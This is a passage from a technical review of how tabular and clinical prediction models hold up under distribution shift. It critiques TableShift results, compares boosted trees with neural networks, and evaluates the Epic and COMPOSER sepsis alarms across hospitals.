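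For readmission and length of stay, all three tree programs lost less accuracy than the rule of always guessing the more common outcome. As the two outcomes approach equal frequency, that guess is right less often, and we would expect even a model that separates patients as well as before to lose some accuracy. The accuracy drops on these two tasks are therefore poor evidence that the models got worse.

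The length-of-stay task also gave boosted trees their clearest advantage. All three were at least 11 percentage points more accurate than the plain network on the shifted patients. The best network, NODE, which imitates a set of decision trees, reached 60.9%, compared with 67.4% for CatBoost. On readmission, however, NODE was the most accurate model for the shifted group, at 62.4%.

None of the four tasks is an external validation. Both intensive-care tasks use records from a single hospital in Boston, and the readmission task pools 130 US hospitals and other facilities without separating them. The sepsis records come from two hospitals, and Gardner and colleagues also tried training on one and testing on the other, finding no gap in accuracy. This is weak evidence that a sepsis model will work at a new hospital, because about 98% of the records are negative, so missed cases barely change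 accuracy.

### Gaps and class proportions

Across all the tasks and models, the size of the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in class proportions. Gardner and colleagues suggest that better methods for handling label shift might therefore reduce the gaps. Part of the correlation is simple arithmetic, though, because

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

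Suppose a model for predicting hospital deaths has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 98% in both insurance groups. Its accuracy is 92.2% if 8.5% of patients die, as in the familiar group, and 89.6% if 12.4% die, as in the shifted group. The shift gap is more than two and a half points, even though the model recognises both patients who die and patients who survive as well in the shifted group as in the familiar one.

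The AUC does not have this problem in a two-class task. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) measured it for tabular foundation models on three of the TableShift tasks. These models, such as TabPFN, are networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. They classify new rows using the labelled rows of the user's table as examples, without further training. The AUCs of the nine models fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the task.

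In one of the three tasks, which concerns home loans, the share of borrowers in serious arrears rises from 26% in the familiar group to 57% in the shifted group. XGBoost's accuracy in TableShift fell from 74.5% to 43.1% on this task, matching the accuracy of predicting that no borrower would fall into serious arrears. The foundation models' AUCs fell only moderately. The comparison is indirect because Loza and colleagues did not run XGBoost, but it suggests that much of the drop in accuracy came from the higher share of borrowers in arrears and an unsuitable classification threshold.

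Another task is to predict from a questionnaire which children have high levels of lead in their blood. The models train on children from better-off households and then classify children from poorer ones. Every TableShift model was as accurate as always answering "no", with 97.1% on the familiar group and 92.0% on the shifted one. The foundation models had their largest drop in AUC on this task, so the questionnaire answers were less useful for ranking the poorer children. Loza and colleagues conclude that label shift matters most for these models, but this result points to the difference in household income instead. Their study includes none of the four hospital tasks.

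### Predicting shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy

Gardner and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on the familiar group also tended to be more accurate on the shifted group, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and models. They infer that improving a model on familiar data is likely to improve it on shifted data too. If so, hospitals could choose a model using the data they already have.

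The correlation gives this inference little support. Based on the class proportions that Gardner and colleagues list, even a rule that always predicts the more common answer in the training data would show a correlation of about 0.84 between familiar and shifted accuracy across the 15 tasks. Sepsis is rare in both groups and readmission is common in both, so any method will score high on sepsis and low on readmission. A developer choosing a model needs to know whether the better model for a given task stays better after the shift.

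In some individual tasks, but not others, the methods that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. In a task on US colleges, CatBoost had the highest accuracy on both, and the weakest methods ranked near the bottom on both. In the home-loan task, CatBoost was less accurate than XGBoost on familiar borrowers (72.7% against 74.5%) but far more accurate on shifted ones (58.2% against 43.1%).

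In the hypertension task, the accuracy of LightGBM and XGBoost differed by less than one percentage point on people of normal weight or below, the group used for training. On heavier people, LightGBM's accuracy was 63.4% and XGBoost's was 58.8%. Gardner and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, and LightGBM stayed at least four points ahead each time. Both programs build boosted trees, and a developer could not have predicted such a large gap from the test results on the training group.

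### Methods designed for robustness

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the examples, but some of the robustness methods in TableShift have a different objective. Group DRO gives extra weight to whichever training group currently has the largest error, so that the network cannot do well overall while performing badly on a small group. DANN trains a network to form internal features that do not reveal which group an example came from, because such features may also work for new groups. Both methods need training data from at least two labelled groups, which only ten of the 15 tasks provide.

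According to Gardner and colleagues, several of these methods narrowed the shift gap only because they were less accurate on familiar data. The published averages for Group DRO and the plain network seem to support this. The plain network's accuracy fell from 84.5% on familiar data to 77.4% under shift (7.1 points), while Group DRO, which trains the same kind of network, fell from 83.2% to 79.1% (4.1 points).

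But the two averages cover different tasks. Only the plain network's average includes the task on pupils' answers, which had by far the largest gaps. Group DRO was impractical for that task because the training data came from about 700 schools and each one counts as a group. On the nine tasks that both methods completed, the plain network's gap is 4.0 points and Group DRO's is 4.1, so the apparent improvement disappears.

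CatBoost's gap on the same nine tasks is 3.5 points and XGBoost's is 4.5. The six methods that, like DANN, are designed for unseen groups have larger gaps, from 4.6 to 6.6 points, and all are less accurate than CatBoost on both familiar and shifted data. Gardner and colleagues also tried Group DRO with three stronger networks on five tasks and found little or no benefit.

### Trees, networks and small groups

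Gardner and colleagues compared the models across all the tasks by expressing each model's accuracy under shift as a share of the best result on that task. CatBoost averaged 99.4%, XGBoost and LightGBM 96.4%, and the plain network 96.1%. Without the home-loan task, which has only 2,220 training records, XGBoost averages about 98% and the plain network stays near 96%. CatBoost has a clear lead, while XGBoost's advantage over a well-tuned network is small and depends on the task.

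A model can also perform poorly on a group that was present in its training data because the group is small. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) tested for this in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, using 17 types of model, eight datasets and more than 340,000 combinations of settings. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups by two characteristics, usually race and sex, and measured robustness mainly by the lowest accuracy in any group.

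Tree-based models matched or beat the methods designed for fairness or robustness on nearly every dataset. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost was significantly better than networks trained with methods such as Group DRO. A specialised method had the best worst-group accuracy on two datasets, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trees also took less computation to train and were less sensitive to their settings, which matters to a hospital without a large technical team. One of the eight datasets was about diabetes, and most of the others covered areas such as income, credit and criminal justice.

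### Missing and irrelevant columns

A shift can also remove information, as when a laboratory stops offering a test or a new record system omits a field. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) trained 24 models on complete tables, then removed columns at test time and replaced each missing number with the average from the training data.

On the four datasets with two classes, XGBoost ranked third with complete data, 13th with a fifth of the columns missing and 23rd with two-fifths missing. With two-fifths missing, it had lost 22% of its original accuracy, compared with 10% for CatBoost and 6% for the plain network. CatBoost ranked second with complete data and fourth with two-fifths of the columns missing. Some networks lost very little accuracy, but several of these were among the worst models with complete data. XGBoost held up better on the four datasets where the task was to predict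 a number, ranking sixth even with three-fifths of the columns missing.

One likely reason for such losses is that a tree may split on a strongly predictive column near its root. If that column holds the same average value for every patient, they all take the same branch, and the splits on the other side are never used. This does not explain why CatBoost performed so much better than XGBoost, since both use boosted trees. Two language models adapted to tables had the best average ranks, though they could handle only the classification tasks.

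The test did not use XGBoost's default branches for missing values, which a hospital could use by leaving the field blank. But if the value was never missing in the training data, that data provided no basis for choosing the default branch, and the result could be just as bad. Retraining the model without the lost column is safer.

Boosted trees have a larger advantage when a table contains many irrelevant columns. A tree uses a column only if splitting on it reduces the error, so a column of noise seldom enters the model. A network starts with weights on every column, and training has to shrink the weights on the useless ones. This may help explain the length-of-stay results, because the two intensive-care tables have so many columns that some of the networks were too large to train.

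*Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts in Microbiome Data?* (Perciballi, Fall and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when irrelevant columns change. Its tables list the amounts of hundreds of gut microbes in each person, and the models predict conditions such as cirrhosis, obesity or type 2 diabetes. The researchers left the most informative microbes unchanged and altered the others by removing common species, adding zeros, or replacing zeros with plausible amounts.

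Replacing zeros did the most damage. One foundation model, TabDPT, lost up to 32 points of AUC on a 100-point scale. XGBoost was the most stable model, but its predictions still changed for 15% to 25% of the people in two of the datasets. Removing common but supposedly irrelevant species from a diabetes dataset of 96 women raised XGBoost's AUC by an average of 5.9 points. XGBoost must have been using the columns for those species, which made its predictions worse, so it is only partly protected against noise when the training set is small.

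The comparison may also favour trees. Perciballi and colleagues used a random forest, another model made of decision trees, to decide how many microbes counted as informative. The protected columns are therefore probably the ones tree models depend on, while a network may have relied on some of the columns that changed.

### Gaps in the training data

Boosted trees have another weakness when the training data have a gap in a feature's range. Suppose a table includes patients aged 20 to 50 and 70 to 90 but none in between. A tree has to place a sudden step somewhere in the gap, while a model made of smooth curves changes gradually across it, which is usually closer to the truth if risk rises steadily with age.

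In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared a smooth additive model with LightGBM. The additive model's prediction is a sum of curves, each depending on one or two columns. The researchers used an algorithm to find a region of each dataset that was hard to predict from the rest, then excluded that region from training and tested the models on it. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison.

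The average difference in R² was 0.25, where a perfect fit scores 1. Much of this came from two datasets with enormous losses for LightGBM, and the median difference was about 0.12. All the tasks were regressions, which predict a number rather than a class, and the gaps in the data were artificial. The result is a good reason to try an additive model when records are sparse for some ages or doses, but it does not show that such models would diagnose patients more reliably at a new hospital.

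### Boosted trees in driving

Early pedestrian detectors applied boosted classifiers to hand-designed image features, such as the strength and direction of edges. Deep networks have largely replaced them for camera images, but boosted trees are used for other driving tasks. Parsa and colleagues (2020) used XGBoost to detect crashes on expressways, and other researchers have used it to predict lane changes. If all the records used to train and test such a model come from one expressway, the results are weak evidence of how it will perform on other roads, where junctions, speed limits and traffic may differ. Holding out whole roads or cities, as TableShift holds out groups of patients, would be a much better test.

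Vehicles also depend on sensors that can fail. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly. Four of its nine datasets come from vehicles. One is used to estimate tyre temperature from the driver's inputs and the car's state, and the other three to estimate the sideways speed of racing cars. All nine involve regression, so they provide only indirect evidence about classifiers.

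Brandt and colleagues compared XGBoost, CatBoost, four networks, and three versions of one network trained specially for robustness. They simulated ten kinds of sensor fault, including a constant offset, a slow drift, random noise and a frozen reading. Each fault affected one sensor at a time, at 20 levels of severity.

Among nine models, XGBoost had the best mean rank for average error under these faults (2.3), followed by CatBoost (2.6) and a recurrent network (3.0). The boosted trees may have ranked well because a tree's output stays constant beyond the training range, which limits the harm from an extreme faulty reading.

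The model that performed best with working sensors was often a poor choice once a sensor failed, so testing on clean data alone can lead an engineer to choose the less reliable system. For tyre temperature, the published figures imply an error of about 2.4 for a convolutional network called ModernTCN and 3.7 for XGBoost when all the sensors work. Under the simulated faults, the network's average error rose to 11.4, while XGBoost's rose only to 4.4.

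Heart-rate estimation from a wrist sensor gave the opposite result. ModernTCN's error rose from about 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute under faults, while XGBoost's rose from 9.5 to 12.4. XGBoost's error grew less in proportion, but that is of little use to a doctor because its estimates were worse both with and without faults. The input is a rapidly changing waveform, which suits a convolutional network much better than a set of trees.

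XGBoost also had some severe failures that its average rank doesn't show. On all four vehicle datasets, at least one fault at 5% to 15% of maximum severity made it no better than always guessing the average. These faults may be more serious than those percentages suggest, because a frozen sensor gives no information at any severity. One network that had learned to reconstruct signals from simulated faults before its main training did much better on this measure, and never became that inaccurate on the three racing datasets. That network could be the safer choice for a car, where a single bad estimate can matter more than a slightly higher average error.

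Detecting the fault also helps. When the system knew which sensor had failed and substituted that sensor's average value, a network trained with randomly missing sensors had only about 3% more error than when all sensors worked. Brandt and colleagues did not test simultaneous failures of several sensors, which a damaged cable might cause. They also trained and tested separate models for each racing session, each with its own combination of car and track, so their results do not show how well the models would work on an unfamiliar road.

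## Two sepsis alarms: boosted trees in hundreds of hospitals and a network that can abstain

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they start, so many hospitals use software that checks patient records for early signs. Two alarms in everyday hospital use provide better evidence than TableShift's sepsis task, in which nearly every model was exactly as accurate as a rule that never raises an alarm.

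One of the two sepsis alarms comes from Epic Systems, which had 42% of the US acute-care market for electronic health records in 2024. The current version of Epic's alarm uses boosted trees. The other alarm, COMPOSER, is a neural network from the University of California San Diego that withholds its prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data. Epic's alarm recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and COMPOSER every hour. If the score is above a set threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor.

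### Epic's first model

The sepsis model that Epic released in 2018 is a penalized logistic regression, not a deep learning model or a gradient-boosted tree classifier. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk with the logistic function. The penalty keeps the weights small during training. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

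Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. The same number of alerts assigned at random would have caught 18% of the cases, with a PPV of about 7%. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, only 183 were both flagged by the model and not treated with timely antibiotics.

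Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Sepsis that nobody recognised is unlikely to appear on a bill, so a test based on billing codes leaves out many of the cases where an alarm would be most useful.

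The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which made the problem worse. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score at 2.15, and the patient's bill later lists sepsis. If the test counts that score, the model appears to have detected the case, although the score only reflected the doctor's suspicion. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after a clinician intervened. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when researchers used only scores from before treatment.

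Late alerts were common in Houston too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. About half of the septic patients who had an alert got it after sepsis began. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, the paper gives a PPV of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7%. That sensitivity overstates the model's performance because it leaves out 1,703 septic patients whose alerts fell outside the six hours. Only 550 of all 5,433 septic patients (10%) had an alert within the six hours before onset.

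A study of nine hospitals found that the first model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. Version 2 shows the same pattern.

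### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model, in 2022. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version. Each health system can retrain version 2 on its own records, a process Epic calls localization. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, Epic specified the inputs and training settings, and the hospitals supplied about 250,000 past encounters.

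*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had localized it. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital. Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals around Atlanta, and MetroHealth contributed a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the alarm caught 60% of septic patients.

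| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

Michigan's PPV follows from the other figures in its column. Of every 1,000 patients, 41 develop sepsis, and the alarm catches 60% of them, or about 25. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. That makes 188 alerts, of which 25, or 13%, are correct.

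Prevalence explains only some of the differences in PPV. Sepsis is less common at Emory than at Michigan, but Emory's PPV is almost twice as high because its alarm wrongly flags 6% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but sepsis is so rare there that its PPV is below Oregon's. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 50%.

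The 60% sensitivity leaves out patients who became septic in the first hour, before a complete blood count was available. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores in that hour until the count is available. These patients made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan, and if they count as missed, the sensitivity there is about 42%. Many of them were probably visibly ill on arrival, so doctors may not have needed an alarm, but a hospital can't rely on version 2 to find such patients.

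The first model ran silently alongside version 2 and did worse at every site, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Boosted trees may not explain much of the improvement, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis in the training data and introduced local training. A fair comparison of the two kinds of model would need a logistic regression trained locally with the same definition of sepsis, and none of these studies includes one.

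Version 2 seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than the first model did. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, however, the AUC did not fall for scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test.

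Doctors' decisions also affect which patients count as having sepsis in these studies, because the definition requires a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ damage. An alert can therefore help make itself correct by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch to version 2, so this effect was probably small.

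### Why each hospital needs its own threshold

Michigan and Emory had both already localized the model, but copying each other's threshold would still cause problems. Michigan's alarm misses 40% of septic patients at its threshold of 14 and would miss more at Emory's 37. Emory's staff would get many more false alerts at 14.

One reason is that the scores run from 0 to 100 but, as Dutta and colleagues note, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Local training also changes the model, so a score of 30 at Michigan comes from a different formula than a score of 30 at Emory.

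Even identical models would need different thresholds to reach the same sensitivity at hospitals with different patients. The threshold for 60% sensitivity is the score that 60% of septic patients reach before onset. A patient who arrives with an obvious infection may quickly get a high score, while a slow infection that develops after weeks on a ward may barely change the score. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

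Longer stays also produce more false alerts, because one high score is enough to flag a patient. If each score had an independent 0.2% chance of being a false alert, a patient with 93 scores, the median at Michigan, would have a 17% chance of at least one, and a patient with 11, the median at MetroHealth, would have a 2% chance. A patient's successive scores are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the share of patients falsely flagged at hospitals with long stays.

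The mix of patients also affects the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The overall AUC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Much of the model's apparent performance therefore came from ranking septic patients above people who were well enough to go home. Dutta and colleagues also tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and found AUCs of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The median stay was about five hours at MetroHealth and almost a day at Michigan, so the difference between their AUCs may reflect the patients more than the quality of the two localized models.

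A single threshold may not suit even all the patients in one hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that a threshold of 25 at three hospitals around Boston wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of patients under 34 but 32% of those over 69.

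TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in localization to handle variation between sites. The first point is fair, since version 2 had an AUC well above 0.65 in all four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The second is harder to accept, because thresholds and PPVs still varied by a factor of two or more after localization. None of the four systems tested the model without localization, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

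A hospital can find a suitable threshold by running the localized model silently for a few months and counting the sepsis cases caught and the false alerts at each threshold. It would have to repeat this after retraining the model, because the meaning of the scores may have changed.

### One alarm and three AUCs

A patient's stay can produce hundreds of scores, and the measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues compared two counting methods on 31,951 hospitalizations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. They used version 2 without localization and the threshold of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation.

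The first method counts each hospitalization once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every correct one.

In the second method, the researchers evaluated each hour separately, starting two hours after admission. They took a patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average AUC was 0.62, and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

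An invented patient with one score an hour shows the difference. Before sepsis begins in hour 40, the score is above 25 only in hours 5 to 10 and in hours 38 and 39. Under the first method, this is a success because a high score came shortly before the sepsis. Under the second, there are six false alerts in hours 5 to 10, six misses in hours 32 to 37, and two correct alerts in hours 38 and 39.

In the first method, a healthy patient who goes home after four hours counts as much as this patient, but in the second that stay adds only a couple of hours that are easy to classify. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. The second method therefore gives far more weight to people who stay in hospital for days, who are sicker and harder to tell apart.

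Tuttle and colleagues consider the first method too optimistic, partly because it uses the time of onset, which nobody knows in advance, to select a septic patient's scores. But their hourly method can be too harsh, because it counts an alert nine hours before sepsis as false even though a doctor would probably welcome the warning.

The same eight-hour limit affects the result for muted alerts. Many hospitals silence the alarm for some hours after it goes off, to spare staff repeated alerts. With an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. If the invented patient had an alert in hour 31, it would count as false, and the silence would then cover every hour in which an alert could count as correct. Some of the drop in AUC may therefore come from the scoring rule. But muting after an early false alert can also silence a later warning that the staff need, particularly if they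 dismissed the first one.

Two other studies found higher AUCs for individual scores, 0.84 at Mass General Brigham for sepsis within eight hours and 0.75 to 0.86 in the four systems for sepsis within four hours. Both used localized models, which may explain part of the difference. They also seem to have pooled scores from different times in the stay, so a model would get a higher AUC by giving high scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins. The Tufts method removes this effect by comparing patients at the same hour.

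The result per hospitalization is more relevant if one high score puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, but the hourly result is closer to a nurse's experience if every high score interrupts the nurse. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who becomes septic within 12 hours.

### Boosted trees on a different kind of patient

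A new threshold cannot help if the model ranks patients wrongly. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (Yadgarov, Rebrova and colleagues, 2026) describes an XGBoost model developed with the records of 575 patients at a Moscow centre. They spent a median of 42 days in intensive care, and more than 95% needed a ventilator. The model's AUC was 0.75 on patients held out from training, but 0.47, slightly worse than random ranking, on 20,000 acutely ill patients in intensive care at Emory University Hospital.

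In acute illness, fast breathing, fever and low blood pressure often accompany sepsis, but the Moscow model associated sepsis with slower breathing, a lower temperature and higher blood pressure. Yadgarov and colleagues suggest that ventilators and drugs to raise blood pressure partly explain this, and that long illness had weakened the patients' immune response. Sepsis also began much later in Moscow, after a median of 233 hours, compared with 35 in the American data. A neural network trained on the same Moscow patients could easily have learned the same misleading patterns.

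The researchers then trained a LightGBM model on a mixture of Moscow patients and acutely ill patients from Boston, and its AUC at Emory was 0.66. They still preferred the specialised model for Moscow, where its AUC was 0.82 against 0.80 for the mixed model, but those figures include patients from the training data. On the held-out Moscow patients, both models had an AUC of 0.75, so there is little sign that adding the Boston patients made the model worse in Moscow.

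### How COMPOSER abstains

COMPOSER can abstain when a patient is unlike those in its training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained it on emergency and intensive-care patients in San Diego (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). Its inputs come from 40 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age.

The network first reduces the influence of old measurements. It multiplies each one by

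2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a constant that the network learns for each variable. A new result has a weight of 1. If α is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two. The inputs have an average of zero, so an old abnormal result gradually moves towards the average. Shashikumar and colleagues chose this design so that the network could take account of a result's age without learning how often doctors order the test, a habit that varies between hospitals.

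A further layer condenses the patient's data for that hour into 40 numbers. A method called conformal prediction then checks whether these numbers resemble earlier examples:

1. Before the model goes into use, the researchers select two "trust sets" from the training data, one of septic and one of non-septic examples. They leave out examples with too many missing values or large prediction errors.
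2. The software compares the new patient's numbers with each example in the septic set by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The sum of the similarities, with its sign reversed, measures how unusual the patient is.
3. It calculates the same measure for every example in the set.
4. The p-value is the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient.
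5. The software repeats the calculation with the non-septic set.
6. If either p-value is above 0.05, the last part of the network calculates a sepsis score. If neither is, COMPOSER labels the case indeterminate.

Suppose each set has 1,000 examples. If 30 septic and 10 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.01, and COMPOSER abstains. If 80 septic examples were at least that unusual, the first p-value would be 0.08 and COMPOSER would score the patient. The p-values measure only how familiar the patient's data look, not the probability of sepsis, and COMPOSER can still be wrong about a patient whose data look familiar.

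If the trust sets were random samples of the training data, the test would reject at most about 5% of similar patients. But in every group of patients, including those from San Diego, COMPOSER labelled at least 24.6% of non-septic hours in intensive care "indeterminate". This is probably because the researchers chose unusually complete and easy examples for the trust sets. "Indeterminate" can therefore mean that a record has gaps or that the case is difficult, even if the patient resembles those in the training data.

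Another weakness of the check is that cosine similarity ignores the size of the numbers. If all 40 were ten times as large, the p-values would stay the same. A patient with extreme values could therefore pass the test if the pattern looked ordinary, and ReLU networks can be both wrong and highly confident on extreme inputs.

Conformal prediction does not require a neural network. Developers could put a similar check in front of a boosted-tree model, using either the patient's original data or the leaf those data reach in each tree. The ability to abstain is therefore not a lasting advantage of networks over trees.

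### COMPOSER at a second hospital

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on later San Diego patients and on Emory patients, who were not in its training data. Its AUC at Emory was 0.925 in intensive care and 0.938 in the emergency department, slightly below the San Diego results of about 0.95 and 0.94. These AUCs are not comparable with those for Epic's version 2, because the test counted an alarm as correct if it came 4 to 48 hours before sepsis, and it suppressed further alarms for six hours after each one.

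The threshold transferred fairly well in intensive care. The researchers had set it for 80% sensitivity on the San Diego training data and left it unchanged at Emory, where sensitivity was 79%. In the emergency department, sensitivity fell from 78% to 71%. These results are encouraging compared with the range of thresholds for Epic's model, but they come from only one new health system.

A plain neural network with the same inputs had an AUC of 0.910 in both Emory groups. In intensive care, it produced 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour, while COMPOSER produced 0.043, or 85% fewer. However, the paper gives the plain network a specificity of 67% and a PPV of 23%, which are hard to reconcile. With sepsis in 3% of patient-hours, that specificity allows a PPV of about 9% at most. The silence after each alarm may have changed which hours counted, but until the figures are explained, the gain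 in AUC is better evidence for COMPOSER than the reduction in false alarms.

The study also included an XGBoost model, but it used only six vital signs, so the result is little evidence of how trees compare with networks. Epic's first model was a more practical comparison because San Diego was already using it. In intensive care, Epic's model had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for COMPOSER. At the published rates, a 20-bed unit would get about 63 false alarms a day from Epic's model and 14 from COMPOSER.

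Abstaining is useful only if staff know what to do next. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest sorting such cases by cause, so that a record with many gaps could prompt a doctor to order more tests. A nurse who sees no alert might otherwise assume the patient is at low risk, even though the model has made no prediction.

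*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a later version of COMPOSER. When the score falls in a range where alerts are often wrong, a language model considers 19 possible diagnoses, including heart failure and influenza. These patients have already passed the conformal check, but it is still uncertain whether they have sepsis or a similar condition.

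### Deaths before and after the alert

The San Diego group also studied whether COMPOSER saved lives (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). They followed septic patients in two emergency departments, 5,065 before the alert went live in December 2022 and 1,152 in the five months after. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. In more than half of cases, they answered that they would notify a doctor immediately.

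In-hospital deaths among septic patients fell from 10.3% before COMPOSER to 9.5% after it was introduced. Because the patients and seasons differed between the two periods, Boussina and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the earlier months, adjusting for factors such as age, severity of illness, COVID-19 and season. They used it to estimate that 11.4% of the later patients would have died without COMPOSER. They therefore credit the alert with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved.

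More than half of that effect comes from the predicted rise in deaths. The observed fall of 0.8 points amounts to about nine lives, which could easily be due to chance. Some rise was plausible because the alert went live at the start of winter, when sepsis deaths tend to increase. But the earlier data covered only one full winter and part of another, both during the pandemic, which is a weak basis for estimating a normal winter.

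The alert may also have changed who counted as septic. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to test and treat more people with mild illness, the death rate among "septic" patients would fall even if no lives were saved. Cases rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If all the extra patients would have survived anyway, the increase alone would have lowered a death rate of 10.3% to 9.3%. Winter infections could also explain the increase. The patients' age and severity scores were similar before and after, which counts against the idea that the extra cases were milder. Dutta and colleagues raise the same concern about a study that linked Epic's first model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis.

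The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves many poorer patients. Both departments introduced the alert at the same time, so the study had no comparison group from the same months. Staff gave recommended sepsis care in 53% of cases, up from 48%, which is a plausible way for an alert to save lives. But the hospitals had also spent six months preparing for the launch, and nurses received training and regular feedback. That attention to sepsis might have improved care even with a simpler alarm or no alarm at all.

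Boussina and colleagues call for randomized trials at several centres. A trial could give some departments COMPOSER and others the same training with a different alarm, which would help separate the effect of the software from that of the accompanying campaign. It should also follow patients without sepsis, whom the San Diego study left out, because false alerts may have led some of them to receive unnecessary antibiotics.

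## Medical image networks: chest X-rays at new hospitals and a mammography trial

The developers of a sepsis alarm choose which columns of the patient record it uses, but a network that classifies X-rays receives the whole image, including the left/right marker, the effects of the scanner's software and any tubes already in the patient's chest. If one of these features often accompanies a disease in the training data, the network will probably learn to use it, because that reduces the training error. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

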